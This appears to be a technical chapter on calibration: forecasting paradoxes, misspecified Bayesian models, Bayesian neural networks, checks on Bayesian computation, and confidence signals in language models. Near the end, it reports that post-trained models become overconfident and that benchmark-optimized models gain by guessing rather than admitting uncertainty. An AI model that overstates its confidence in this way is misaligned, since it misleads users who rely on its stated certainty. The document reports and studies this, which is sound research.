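A forecast of 30 percent produces an 80 percent chance of rain, and a forecast of 70 percent produces a 30 percent chance. No forecast equals the chance it produces. If the forecaster keeps repeating some forecast, the share of those days with rain approaches a number different from the forecast.

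A simpler opponent doesn't need chance. Belot (2013), crediting Oakes and Dawid, gives a version in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* in which it snows exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. A tester looks separately at the days with forecasts below 50 percent and at all other days. It snows on every day in the first group, so each of those forecasts is more than 50 points too low, and it never snows in the second, so each of those is at least 50 points too high. At least one group must keep growing, and its average error never shrinks towards zero.

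The forecaster from the last section, who announces (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r snowy days in n, fares as follows.

| Day | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Dry |
| 2 | 1/3 | Snow |
| 3 | 2/4 | Dry |
| 4 | 2/5 | Snow |
| 5 | 3/6 | Dry |
| 6 | 3/7 | Snow |

The pattern continues forever, with snow on half the days and forecasts approaching 50 percent, so the forecaster passes the plain calibration test. But it never snows when the forecast is exactly 50 percent, and always snows when it is slightly lower. A forecaster with a richer model would notice the alternation but still fail, because as soon as it gave snow a 90 percent chance on an even day, that day would be dry.

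Kusum's predictor, which is calibrated on every sequence, does not contradict this result, because the tests in Kusum's theorem taper off smoothly. A smooth test gives nearly the same weight to a forecast of 50 percent and one of 49.9 percent, so the errors on the two kinds of day cancel. Oakes's formula also depends on its jump at one half. If the chance of rain varied continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast would equal the chance it produced, and the forecaster could choose that forecast.

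Some events, unlike real weather, depend on the forecast. For example, a prediction of heavy traffic on a road can lead drivers to take other routes.

### How rare the failures are

According to Belot, Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that every forecasting method fails the test of low and other days on uncountably many sequences. For any single method, the opponent can set the weather against the forecaster on nine days out of every ten, which is enough to make it fail, and there are uncountably many ways to fill in the remaining days. Schervish also showed that there are uncountably many sequences on which all computable methods (those a computer program could carry out) fail. He concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability".

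Dawid answered that the sequences that defeat every computable method are still sparse, because every computable Bayesian forecaster gives the whole set of them probability zero. Such a set is said to have measure zero, and it can still be uncountable. For example, the Cantor set, which contains the numbers from 0 to 1 that can be written in base 3 without the digit 1, is uncountable, yet a number picked uniformly at random from that range has probability zero of belonging to it.

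Belot replied using a different notion of size, taken from topology. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite record can be extended to a longer finite record that no sequence in the set begins with. A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. Mathematicians often call a property typical if the sequences that lack it form a meagre set. Belot proved that every forecasting method typically fails to be calibrated, in this sense of typical.

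The proof uses a game in which two players take turns extending a weather record, each adding any finite number of days. The second player wins if the forecaster is not calibrated on the resulting infinite record. If the second player can always win, the records on which the forecaster is calibrated form a meagre set. Suppose the first player has written 1,000 days on which the forecaster was perfectly calibrated, both on days with forecasts below 50 percent and on the rest. The second player now makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. Within about 1,000 more days, the average error in one of the two groups reaches 25 points. The first player can add days that bring the error back down, but the second player can raise an average error to 25 points again on every turn, so the two averages can't both go to zero. Since there are only countably many computable forecasting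 methods, none of them is calibrated on a typical sequence.

So the same failures can have a probability of zero and yet be typical. For example, if a coin is fair, the sequences of tosses in which the share of heads settles at one half have a probability of 1. They are also a meagre set, because after any finite record one can add enough heads to bring the share above 90 percent, then enough tails to bring it below 10 percent, and so on forever. The topological notion depends only on whether such extensions exist, while probability also depends on how likely they are. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, it takes 4,000 heads in a row to reach 90 percent, and a fair coin does this with a probability of about 1 in 10¹²⁰⁴.

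In a topologically typical sequence, the frequencies never settle down but keep swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 100 percent. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018) rejects the topological standard for a related reason, that it would force a Bayesian to hold extreme prior opinions about how frequencies behave in the long run. Dawid's answer also has a weakness, since the failures have measure zero according to the forecasters whose certainty is in dispute. We can't infer from either notion how often a forecaster will meet such a sequence, because that depends on what produces the data.

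Belot thinks this is a difficulty for philosophers who hold that rationality requires coherent probabilities and Bayesian updating, but not especially for practical statisticians. Those philosophers must accept that rationality also requires certainty of success at a task where failure is typical. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot makes a broader argument of this kind about whether Bayesians can doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth.

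One response is to weaken the laws of probability. The convergence theorems rely on countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, argues that a Bayesian who rejects this rule is free to doubt its own convergence to the truth. Gong and colleagues (2020), in a note in *Ergo*, object that the "modest" probabilities Elga proposes make room for worse ones, which converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. Dawid believed that dropping countable additivity would not change his general conclusion.

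### Calibration without knowledge

The snow opponent wins because it knows the forecast before it chooses the weather. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster can win by drawing its forecasts at random. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and the full history, but it must choose the weather before seeing the draw. Suppose the forecaster draws 49 or 51 percent with equal chances. The opponent can no longer arrange for snow on the 49s and dry weather on the 51s, so both groups end up with about the same share of snowy days. If that share is 50 percent, each forecast is off by only 1 point. If it is higher, the forecaster moves to a higher pair of numbers.

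*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game over a fixed number of days. The forecaster tries to keep the miscalibration score (the first term in the breakdown of the Brier score) low, and the opposing player, Nature, tries to make it high. The forecaster may use only the forecasts 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1.

Suppose first that Nature must reveal its strategy before play begins, including the probabilities of any random choices. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each day and announce the nearest permitted number. A martingale argument like Dawid's shows that its expected miscalibration is at most 1/k if the number of days is much larger than k³. The minimax theorem states that in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it makes no difference which side reveals its randomized strategy first. The forecaster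 must therefore have a randomized strategy that does just as well without knowing Nature's strategy. The argument proves only that the forecaster's strategy exists. Even for ten days and forecasts in steps of 10 points, the forecaster has 11¹⁰²³ deterministic strategies to mix. Other proofs show more about how to construct the strategy.

So passing a calibration test is no evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the weather. Making the test harder does not help much, as Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 for tests that end after a fixed number of days. If such a test passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at least 95 percent of the time, whatever those probabilities are, then an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can also pass it at least 95 percent of the time, on every sequence. Foster and Vohra explain that choosing the true probabilities by lottery would not defeat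 every forecaster. A lottery over probability distributions is itself a probability distribution, so a forecaster who was told of the lottery could use it to forecast.

Some tests avoid Sandroni's result by comparing forecasters. One by Feinberg and Stewart, described in Foster and Vohra's survey, checks whether each forecaster is calibrated on days grouped by the other's forecasts as well as its own. In the earlier example of rain on every odd day, the forecaster who always says 50 percent fails this test when compared with the one who alternates between 100 and 0 percent, because it always rains on the days when the other says 100. Other tests use limits on computing power. Fortnow and Vohra devised a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which is probably infeasible.

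Calibrated forecasts from a source that knows little still have some value. Foster and Hart (2025), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that calibration is equivalent to a guarantee for people who take the best action for each forecast. In any decision with bounded payoffs, they could not have done noticeably better in the long run by treating some forecast as a different number.

### Treating one's own model as an outside system

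The 1982 paper grew out of discussions with doctors. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), Dawid recalls regular meetings at the Royal College of Physicians about how to make the best use of limited medical resources, where probabilistic predictions came up at one point. Dawid concluded from the paradox that forecasters should hold their own probability distributions as tentatively as doctors hold a statistical system for diagnosis. Doctors use such a system, tuned on one group of patients, to diagnose new ones only for as long as it seems to work. Nobody thought the system infallible, so they modify or discard it when its predictions clearly conflict with what happens to patients, even though its own probabilities ruled out such a conflict.

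In practice, this means choosing in advance a form of poor calibration that is very improbable under Π over a long record, and doubting Π if it occurs. The choice must come first because anyone who searches enough test sets afterwards will find a bad one by chance. The forecaster with the fair coin could decide to check its first 100 forecasts between 79 and 80 percent, and to doubt its model if 60 or fewer of those tosses land heads. The probability of that result is less than 1 in 50,000 under its model, but about 98 percent with a fair coin.

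Dawid saw that this resembles classical hypothesis testing and could not find clear logical principles for applying it in detail. The position was also unusual for a Bayesian. Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that he could not recall Lindley being interested in testing Bayesian models, or having any answer to the problem beyond Cromwell's rule.

A forecaster who abandons Π after a bad record is incoherent, and Dawid acknowledged that nothing guarantees better calibration afterwards. If the forecaster adopts a new coherent model, Oakes's argument applies to that model too.

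## Checking the assumptions behind a learned Bayesian model

Dawid advised holding a model tentatively, which requires some idea of where it could be wrong. Suppose only 20 percent of the coins in the box land heads 80 percent of the time, and the rest land heads 20 percent of the time. The Bayesian still believes the two kinds are equally common, so after one head it forecasts another with probability 0.68. But in 1,000 draws, 160 of the 200 coins that favour heads and 160 of the 800 others land heads on the first toss. Of these 320 coins, 128 + 32 = 160 land heads again, so the true frequency is 0.50. After a first tail, the forecast is 0.32 and the true frequency is 0.24.

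### Which errors more data repairs

Further tosses of the same coin soon make this error harmless. Before any toss, the true odds that a coin favours heads are 1 to 4, while the Bayesian assumes 1 to 1. Each head multiplies the odds by 4, so the wrong prior has the same effect as one extra head. After eight heads in ten tosses, the Bayesian gives the next toss a 0.7999 probability of heads, and the right prior would give 0.7994.

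But if the Bayesian's belief about the box is fixed, the error returns with every new coin. After a million coins, it would still put the chance of a second head at 0.68 after a first head. To learn the make-up of the box, it needs a model in which the share s of coins that favour heads is unknown and has its own prior. The chance of heads on a first toss is then 0.2 + 0.6s. If 320 of 1,000 coins land heads on their first toss, s must be about 0.2, give or take 0.05, and the forecast after one head moves to about 0.50.

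These repairs work because the model allows for the truth. Misspecification, a mismatch between the process that produces the data and what the model assumes or allows, is more serious when the model rules out the truth. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but that collecting more data generally does not help if no setting of the model's parameters matches the process that generates them.

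The fair coin in the last section was such a case, because the forecaster allowed only for coins that land heads 80 or 20 percent of the time. If the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the posterior settles in the long run on the 80 percent hypothesis, which is the closer of the two to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of an outcome and its probability under the hypothesis. The forecasts end up 20 percentage points too high, and the forecaster becomes more certain of them with more tosses.

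Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use the same two hypotheses to show that the posterior also takes longer to settle when neither is true. After 50 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, there is about a 10 percent chance that heads do not outnumber tails, in which case the posterior does not yet lean towards the closer hypothesis. When one hypothesis is true and the coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, that chance is about 2 in a million.

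A model can also give the right estimate with the wrong amount of certainty. Suppose a clerk enters every measurement in a file twice, and the Bayesian treats the copies as independent. The estimate still converges on the true value. But the posterior is too narrow by a factor of √2, and once the prior has lost its influence, a 95 percent credible interval contains the truth only 83 percent of the time, however long the file is. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/2 corrects this, because each entry then counts as half a measurement. Statisticians call such an exponent a learning rate. According to Jewson, a single learning rate cannot in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter.

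### A regression that goes wrong

Grünwald and van Ommen built a prediction problem in which a wrong assumption about noise does much more damage. The task was to predict a number Y from up to 50 other numbers, of which only the first four mattered. The Bayesian averaged over models that used different numbers of these predictors. All the models assumed that Y scatters around its predicted value by the same amount everywhere.

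A coin toss determined each case in the data. On heads, Y and all the predictors were exactly zero. On tails, the case was ordinary but had twice the noise variance of a control experiment in which the assumption was true. The average noise variance was therefore the same in both experiments.

Although the zero cases lie exactly on the line that the Bayesian should find, the posterior moved to models with far more than four predictors. Over roughly the first 100 cases, the squared prediction error was about three times that of the best available model. The Bayesian was also overconfident, because its actual errors were larger than it predicted. It recovered only with very large samples, and more slowly with 100 possible predictors than with 50. In the control experiment, it did well on every measure.

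The trouble arises because the Bayesian forecasts with a mixture of models. A theorem guarantees that the mixture does well on the logarithmic score, which depends on the probability given to what happened. For a single model in this problem, a good logarithmic score implies a small squared error, but a mixture of several bad models can score well even though its average prediction is poor.

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is again a learning rate below 1, about 0.4 in one version of the experiment. They choose the rate by scoring how well single models drawn from the posterior predict each new case, instead of scoring the mixture. Choosing it by standard Bayesian methods failed. The remedy made the forecasts far better in the main experiment and only slightly worse in the control. They admit that the setup was "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way.

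### How a Bayesian neural network works

A neural network computes its output from an input using weights, numbers that training adjusts. It can have millions of weights or more. Ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over all settings instead. The prior is usually a bell curve around zero for each weight. The likelihood of a setting is the probability that the network with those weights gives to the correct answers in the training data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior.

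To classify a new input x, the Bayesian averages the answers of all possible networks, weighted by the posterior:

P(y | x, data) = ∫ P(y | x, w) P(w | data) dw.

The forecast of 0.68 was the same kind of average, with two kinds of coin in place of the networks. But nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of realistic size. Practitioners draw a number of settings w₁, …, w_S from an approximation to the posterior and take a plain average:

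P(y | x, data) ≈ (1/S) × [P(y | x, w₁) + … + P(y | x, w_S)].

If four sampled networks give the answer "cat" probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.30, the forecast is 0.79.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that averaging matters especially for neural networks because many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions on new inputs. A single network's predictions do not show this disagreement. Wilson and Izmailov regard a deep ensemble, a set of networks from separate training runs, as an approximation to the same average. In their experiments, a deep ensemble could come closer to the Bayesian forecast than standard Bayesian approximations did.

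The guarantee of calibration applies to the exact posterior of a correct model, so it can fail in three places:

- **The prior** may give too much probability to the wrong networks.
- **The likelihood** may misdescribe how the data arise, for example by treating near-duplicate photographs as independent.
- **The approximation** may differ from the true posterior.

*Calibration-Aware Bayesian Learning* (Huang, Park and Simeone, 2023) notes that a misspecified prior or likelihood is hard to detect in practice. It therefore adds a penalty for calibration error to the training objective instead of relying on the Bayesian guarantee alone.

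### The cold posterior effect

In 2020, a set of experiments suggested that at least one of the three was badly wrong in common networks. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled networks from the posterior raised to the power 1/T, where T is a "temperature". The ordinary posterior has T = 1. At T = 0.1, a cold posterior, each training example counts ten times, as if the data set contained ten copies of it. (Temperature scaling, a method for correcting a finished network's confidence, changes the outputs and not the distribution over weights.)

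On a standard collection of small photographs, the average over networks sampled at T = 1 predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Accuracy improved markedly at temperatures below 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the average did better than the single network. Cold posteriors (T < 1) also improved the Brier score and the expected calibration error. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures were roughly between 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1.

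The finding is puzzling because a cold posterior gives the data more than full weight, while the usual remedy for misspecification is to give them less. Wenzel and colleagues looked for the cause in all three places.

They found little wrong with the approximation. In small networks, T = 1 was best on average for data generated from the prior, as it has to be. Their fast sampling method also agreed closely with a slower one that has no bias. In the large networks, where that comparison was not feasible, the sampler passed their other tests of accuracy.

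The likelihood was harder to rule out as the cause. Common training techniques, such as showing the network flipped and cropped copies of each photograph, do not correspond to any proper likelihood. The effect remained in an image network modified to avoid these techniques, although Wenzel and colleagues describe that experiment as slightly inconclusive. The effect also appeared in their text network, which had a proper likelihood without modification.

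Wenzel and colleagues found the clearest fault in the prior. A typical network drawn from it assigned most photographs to the same few classes, whatever the pictures showed. This follows from the bell curves on the weights, although no one believes it about photographs. The effect was stronger in larger networks. No width for the bell curves removed it, so they concluded that the prior plays a part but may not be the only cause.

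Wilson and Izmailov had argued that a cold posterior in one model is the ordinary posterior of another model with a different likelihood, which would mean there is no problem to explain. Wenzel and colleagues reject that argument as mistaken. They found a 2019 analysis by Masegosa compelling, but not a full explanation of why cold posteriors do well. Masegosa's analysis shows that when a model is misspecified, a distribution that favors disagreement among the sampled networks can predict better than the Bayesian posterior.

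### Whether these networks can make confident predictions

A more recent paper, *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (Fisher and Marzouk, 2025), avoids most of the approximation by simplifying the prior. Fisher and Marzouk drew 200,000 random settings for the inner weights of a two-layer network and gave all other inner settings a probability of zero. They kept a bell-curve prior for the final layer, so the prediction for each inner setting is a bell curve with an exact formula. The full Bayesian prediction is the average of these 200,000 curves, weighted by how well each setting accounts for the training data.

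Fisher and Marzouk found that several settings of a network's inner weights often fit the data well but predicted quite different values for a new input, so the full predictive distribution had several separate peaks. They conclude that approximations built around one trained network are overconfident because they cover only one of these peaks.

They next constructed inner settings that all fit the training data equally well, and let the data set, the number of inputs and the width of the network grow in proportion. The variance of the predictions increased instead of shrinking. In the coin box example, more tosses made the prior irrelevant because the model stayed the same size, but if the model grows along with the data, the prior may never lose its influence.

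A wide prediction can still be calibrated, but in such a network its width depends on a prior that may not describe anyone's beliefs, as with the photographs. The experiments used small networks, mostly artificial data and a finite list of settings, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to large trained networks.

Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, take a more practical approach that starts from one trained network. They use a Laplace approximation, a bell curve over the weights centred on their trained values. The curve is narrow in directions where a small change in the weights would spoil the fit to the data. The full curve is too large to compute, so they vary the weights only along the few directions that the data constrain most.

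They also average the errors on the training examples instead of summing them, so a thousand examples together carry the weight of one. With the usual sum, the bell curve shrinks in these directions as the data set grows, and the intervals become too narrow.

Edeling and Coveney add directions one at a time until their 90 percent intervals contain at least 90 percent of a set of examples withheld from training. Three directions were enough for a network with about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients. With the usual sum, the intervals contained only about 60 percent of the withheld values, even with 50 directions.

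The coverage in this method comes from the stopping rule, not from Bayes' rule. An independent test needs a further set of examples, because the withheld ones determined where to stop. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, adds that nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's fabrications.

### Testing the computation

Highfield describes how engineers distinguish verification, or "solving the equations right", from validation, or "solving the right equations". Verifying a Bayesian model means checking that the program computes the posterior implied by its prior and likelihood, which can be done with simulation-based calibration. As before, the tester draws a true value from the prior, simulates data with it, runs the program, and ranks the true value among the posterior draws. With 99 draws, for example, the rank runs from 0 to 99. The tester repeats this many times and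 plots a histogram of the ranks, which should be roughly flat if the program is correct, by the calibration identity.

Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 rounds for each bar of the histogram. The histogram's shape helps to identify the fault. Posteriors that are too narrow produce a U shape, and posteriors that are too wide produce a hump. If high ranks are too common, the posteriors are centred too low. Spikes at the two ends can mean that successive draws from the posterior are too similar, and keeping only some of the draws can correct this.

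The check takes a lot of computation because, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out, it requires fitting the model many times. It also fails to catch a program that ignores the data and returns the prior, because the true value and the 99 draws then all come from the same distribution and the ranks are uniform.

In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022), Modrák, Moon and colleagues solve this by ranking a quantity that also depends on the data. A good choice is the likelihood of the simulated data under each parameter value. The value that generated the data usually makes them more probable than a random draw from the prior does, so if the program ignores the data, the true value ranks too high too often.

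The check can also miss an error that affects only some data sets. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that the check averages over the whole prior, so errors in opposite directions can cancel and an error in a small region can go unnoticed. Its example is a model for 50 groups with five observations each. Two equivalent ways of programming the model passed the usual check, even with many repetitions, although both gave wrong posteriors for some data.

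Their alternative focuses on the data at hand. They run the program on the real data, draw a parameter value from the resulting posterior, and use it to simulate more data. They then run the program on the real and simulated data together and rank the value among the new posterior draws. The first posterior serves as the prior for the second run, so the calibration identity applies again. This check exposed the error in the 50-group model. Without the real data in the second run, even exact inference would fail the check, which is the problem Cai and colleagues found with draws from a posterior.

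Since no version of the test can detect a wrong model, Modrák and colleagues advise combining it with checks against real data.

### Testing the model against the world

Held-out calibration compares confidence with accuracy, group by group, on real cases not used to fit or adjust the model. We can apply both checks to the coin box. The Bayesian's model has equal numbers of 80 and 20 percent coins, and so does the real box, except where the table shows a different mix. All figures are for coins whose first toss was a head.

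| Fault | Forecast of a second head | Frequency in simulations | Frequency in the real box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Wrong prior: only a fifth of real coins favour heads | 68% | 68% | 50% |
| Wrong likelihood: all real coins are fair | 68% | 68% | 50% |
| Program counts the first toss twice | 76% | 68% | 68% |
| Program ignores the first toss | 50% | 68% | 68% |

The simulations reveal the two programming faults but neither of the wrong assumptions. The real coins reveal all four faults but do not identify the cause. A wrong prior and a wrong likelihood produce the same figures here. To tell them apart, one could toss a few of the coins 100 times each. Each coin will land heads about 80 or about 20 times if only the prior is wrong, and about 50 times if the coins are fair.

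As with the Markov chain, errors can cancel within a group. The program that ignores the first toss forecasts 50 percent for every coin, so it passes either check unless the tester separates the coins by their first toss. Grouping by something other than confidence, such as whether a photograph is blurred or sharp, can also reveal such errors in a neural network.

Held-out calibration tests also have limits. They need many cases, about 2,000 to detect a gap of 2 points in a group with forecasts near 68 percent. A good result applies only to cases like those in the test, so it may not hold if the data change. The tests also cover only predictions, because nobody can look up the "true" weights of a network and compare them with the posterior. Two programs with very different posteriors over the weights can make the same predictions on every held-out case but different predictions on inputs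 outside the test.

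## Choosing which confidence signal to read from a language model

An image classifier has one obvious measure of confidence, the probability it gives to the class it picks. A language model answers in free text, and several numbers could count as its confidence in an answer. These numbers often differ, and some take many times more computation to obtain than others.

### Four signals for one answer

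A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one, so reading these probabilities requires no extra computation. When the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, the probability of that letter can serve directly as the confidence.

Confidence is harder to read from longer answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of the question "What is the capital of France?", which a model might answer with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives these replies with probabilities of 40, 30 and 24 percent, and names some other city the remaining 6 percent of the time. The full sentence has a probability of only 24 percent, mainly because the model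 could have given the same answer in other words.

A second option is the probability of the last word alone, given the words before it. If the model starts with "The" a quarter of the time and then always continues the same way up to "is", the probability of "Paris" at that point is the whole sentence's probability, 0.24, divided by 0.25, or 0.96. A third option is the geometric mean of the six words' probabilities, which keeps long answers from scoring low just for being long. Here it is the sixth root of 0.24, or 0.79.

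Semantic confidence is the share of a model's sampled answers that have the same meaning as its most common answer, so differences in wording don't affect it. Nakkiran and colleagues sample 50 answers to each question. For free-text answers, they use a second language model to extract the core of each one and group those that agree. In the example, about 47 of the 50 answers would name Paris, so the semantic confidence would be about 0.94.

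Verbalized confidence is a probability that the model writes in its reply when someone asks for it. It takes only a few more tokens and works with chatbots whose developers don't reveal token probabilities. The model in the example might well write 100 percent.

The fourth signal comes from a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) to predict whether an answer is right. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) builds a probe for models that grade other models' work. It records the activations at the last token, labels each case by whether the verdict was right, and fits a linear regression. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) uses activations recorded while the model writes its answer, and takes the classifier's probability of "correct" as the confidence.

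Running a trained probe takes almost no computation, but training it requires labelled answers. The experiments on probe design in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) used 600 labelled answers for training and 400 for testing in each subject area. Simple linear probes were the best calibrated, and larger probes overfitted.

| Signal | Reading for "The capital of France is Paris" | What it requires |
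|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.24, 0.79 or 0.96, depending on the method | Access to the probabilities |
| Semantic confidence | 0.94 | Many answers to each question and a way to group them |
| Verbalized confidence | 1.00 | A request for a number |
| Probe | Perhaps 0.98 | Access to the activations and hundreds of labelled answers |

One right answer doesn't tell us which reading to trust.

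Token probabilities also depend on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer fixed and computed the geometric mean of its token probabilities in different contexts. The average score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The ranking of answers also changed, with the AUROC rising from 0.57 to 0.76. Verbalized confidence for the same answers had an AUROC of 0.70, which is better than the token score after the bare question but worse than the token score after the original prompt. Reports of token probabilities should therefore include the prompt.

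### Why text prediction tends to produce calibration

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Its training loss on a passage is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that passage. Like the Brier score, this loss is strictly proper, so only a model that reports the true probabilities minimizes the expected loss. No real model reaches that minimum, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration requires only that training has already made the easy improvements.

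Suppose that a model gives 70 percent of its probability to one meaning on a certain group of questions, and this favoured meaning is right only 60 percent of the time. A simple adjustment would help. On each of these questions, multiply the probability of every reply with the favoured meaning by 6/7 and the probability of every other reply by 4/3. The favoured meaning now has 60 percent and the others share 40 percent. When the favoured meaning is right, the loss goes up by ln(7/6), or 0.154. When it is wrong, the loss goes down by ln(4/3), or 0.288. The average change is

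0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023.

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, so if correcting a base model's probabilities would lower the loss, a well-trained one should already include that correction. The argument is similar to Kusum's proof, in which a rival hypothesis that corrected the Bayesian's forecasts would have fit the data better.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss on them. They assume the next step in the argument, that base models have already made every improvement that is easy to learn, and can prove only weaker versions of it.

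The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its own answers would be spread over the possible meanings. It needs this prediction because making "Paris" less likely requires changing its probabilities from the first token onwards, when "The" or "It's" could still lead to any city. It doesn't have to identify the right meaning. The model can plausibly make this prediction for the capital of France, but in a long calculation it usually cannot predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps.

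To test this condition, Nakkiran and colleagues used grade-school maths problems and five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a small add-on for each model to predict the model's final answers from the question alone, in each of three answer styles. Models were well calibrated when the add-on predicted the spread of their answers well. The add-on predicted poorly, and calibration was worse, for step-by-step answers and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers.

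The theory covers only questions similar to the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by miscalibration on, for example, questions about common human misconceptions. They also offer an explanation for the severe overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found in some image classifiers in 2017. Developers of image classifiers often keep training as long as accuracy improves, even after the loss on new images has started to rise, while developers of language models watch the loss and stop before it rises.

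### Base models that answer directly

The main evidence comes from more than 650 tests of base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. Nakkiran and colleagues used four question sets: grade-school maths (GSM8K), mostly competition-level maths (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA), and factual questions chosen because they were hard for earlier OpenAI models (SimpleQA). Each test used up to 10,000 questions, with five examples in the prompt and 50 sampled answers per question.

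Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on all four sets when they answered in a few words or a single sentence. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as the largest. Calibration error was unrelated to accuracy, so a small model that gets most of the hard factual questions wrong also has low semantic confidence on them.

### What post-training changes

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example replies. Developers then usually train it on human preferences between replies, or use reinforcement learning to reward right answers. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the text-prediction loss, so the argument for calibration can still apply, but the later stages use other objectives.

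Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated. The third version was also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones, and it was significantly miscalibrated. Many of the other post-trained models they tested were also miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

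This can happen when a model is rewarded simply for right answers. The model does best by always giving the likeliest answer, just as the linear score from the first section favours reporting 100 percent for the likelier outcome. The reward therefore pushes the model's semantic confidence to 100 percent unless developers add a term that rewards calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a related incentive, in which models optimized for benchmarks do better by guessing because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

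Researchers first noticed in token probabilities that post-training can harm calibration. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that larger models were better calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report showed that the base model was well calibrated on such questions and that post-training made its calibration worse.

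More recent measurements show how large the effect is. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They ran the post-trained versions both with and without the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. These are the averages over the six models:

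| | Base model | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 72% | 73% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The post-trained models answered more questions correctly, but their probabilities were worse overall, even by the Brier score, which also rewards discrimination. Calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 in the largest Llama model, but from 0.06 to 0.42 in the smallest Gemma model.

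Supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) used two benchmarks covering 29 and 42 languages. After fine-tuning on data in widely used languages, models became more confident even in languages with little training data, although their accuracy there barely improved.

Another experiment suggests that the effects of successive training stages can add up. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to produce random answers with given probabilities, and measured how far the resulting distribution was from the requested one on a scale from 0 to 1. For OLMo-2, the distance was 0.24 for the base version, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. The experiment tested sampling rather than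 calibration, but semantic confidence relies on sampling.

Sometimes post-training also destroys the information in token probabilities. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) found that many post-trained models put nearly all their probability on one answer letter for almost every question. No relabelling of the numbers can repair this, as with the forecaster who always says 50 percent. Mistral's models were an exception. Among models trained to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 largely kept their calibration, while gpt-oss and Magistral lost it. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training are responsible, but the developers have not published enough detail to check.

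### Step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning can worsen the calibration of base models too. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on maths problems when they had to answer immediately, but underconfident on the same kinds of problem when they wrote out their reasoning first.

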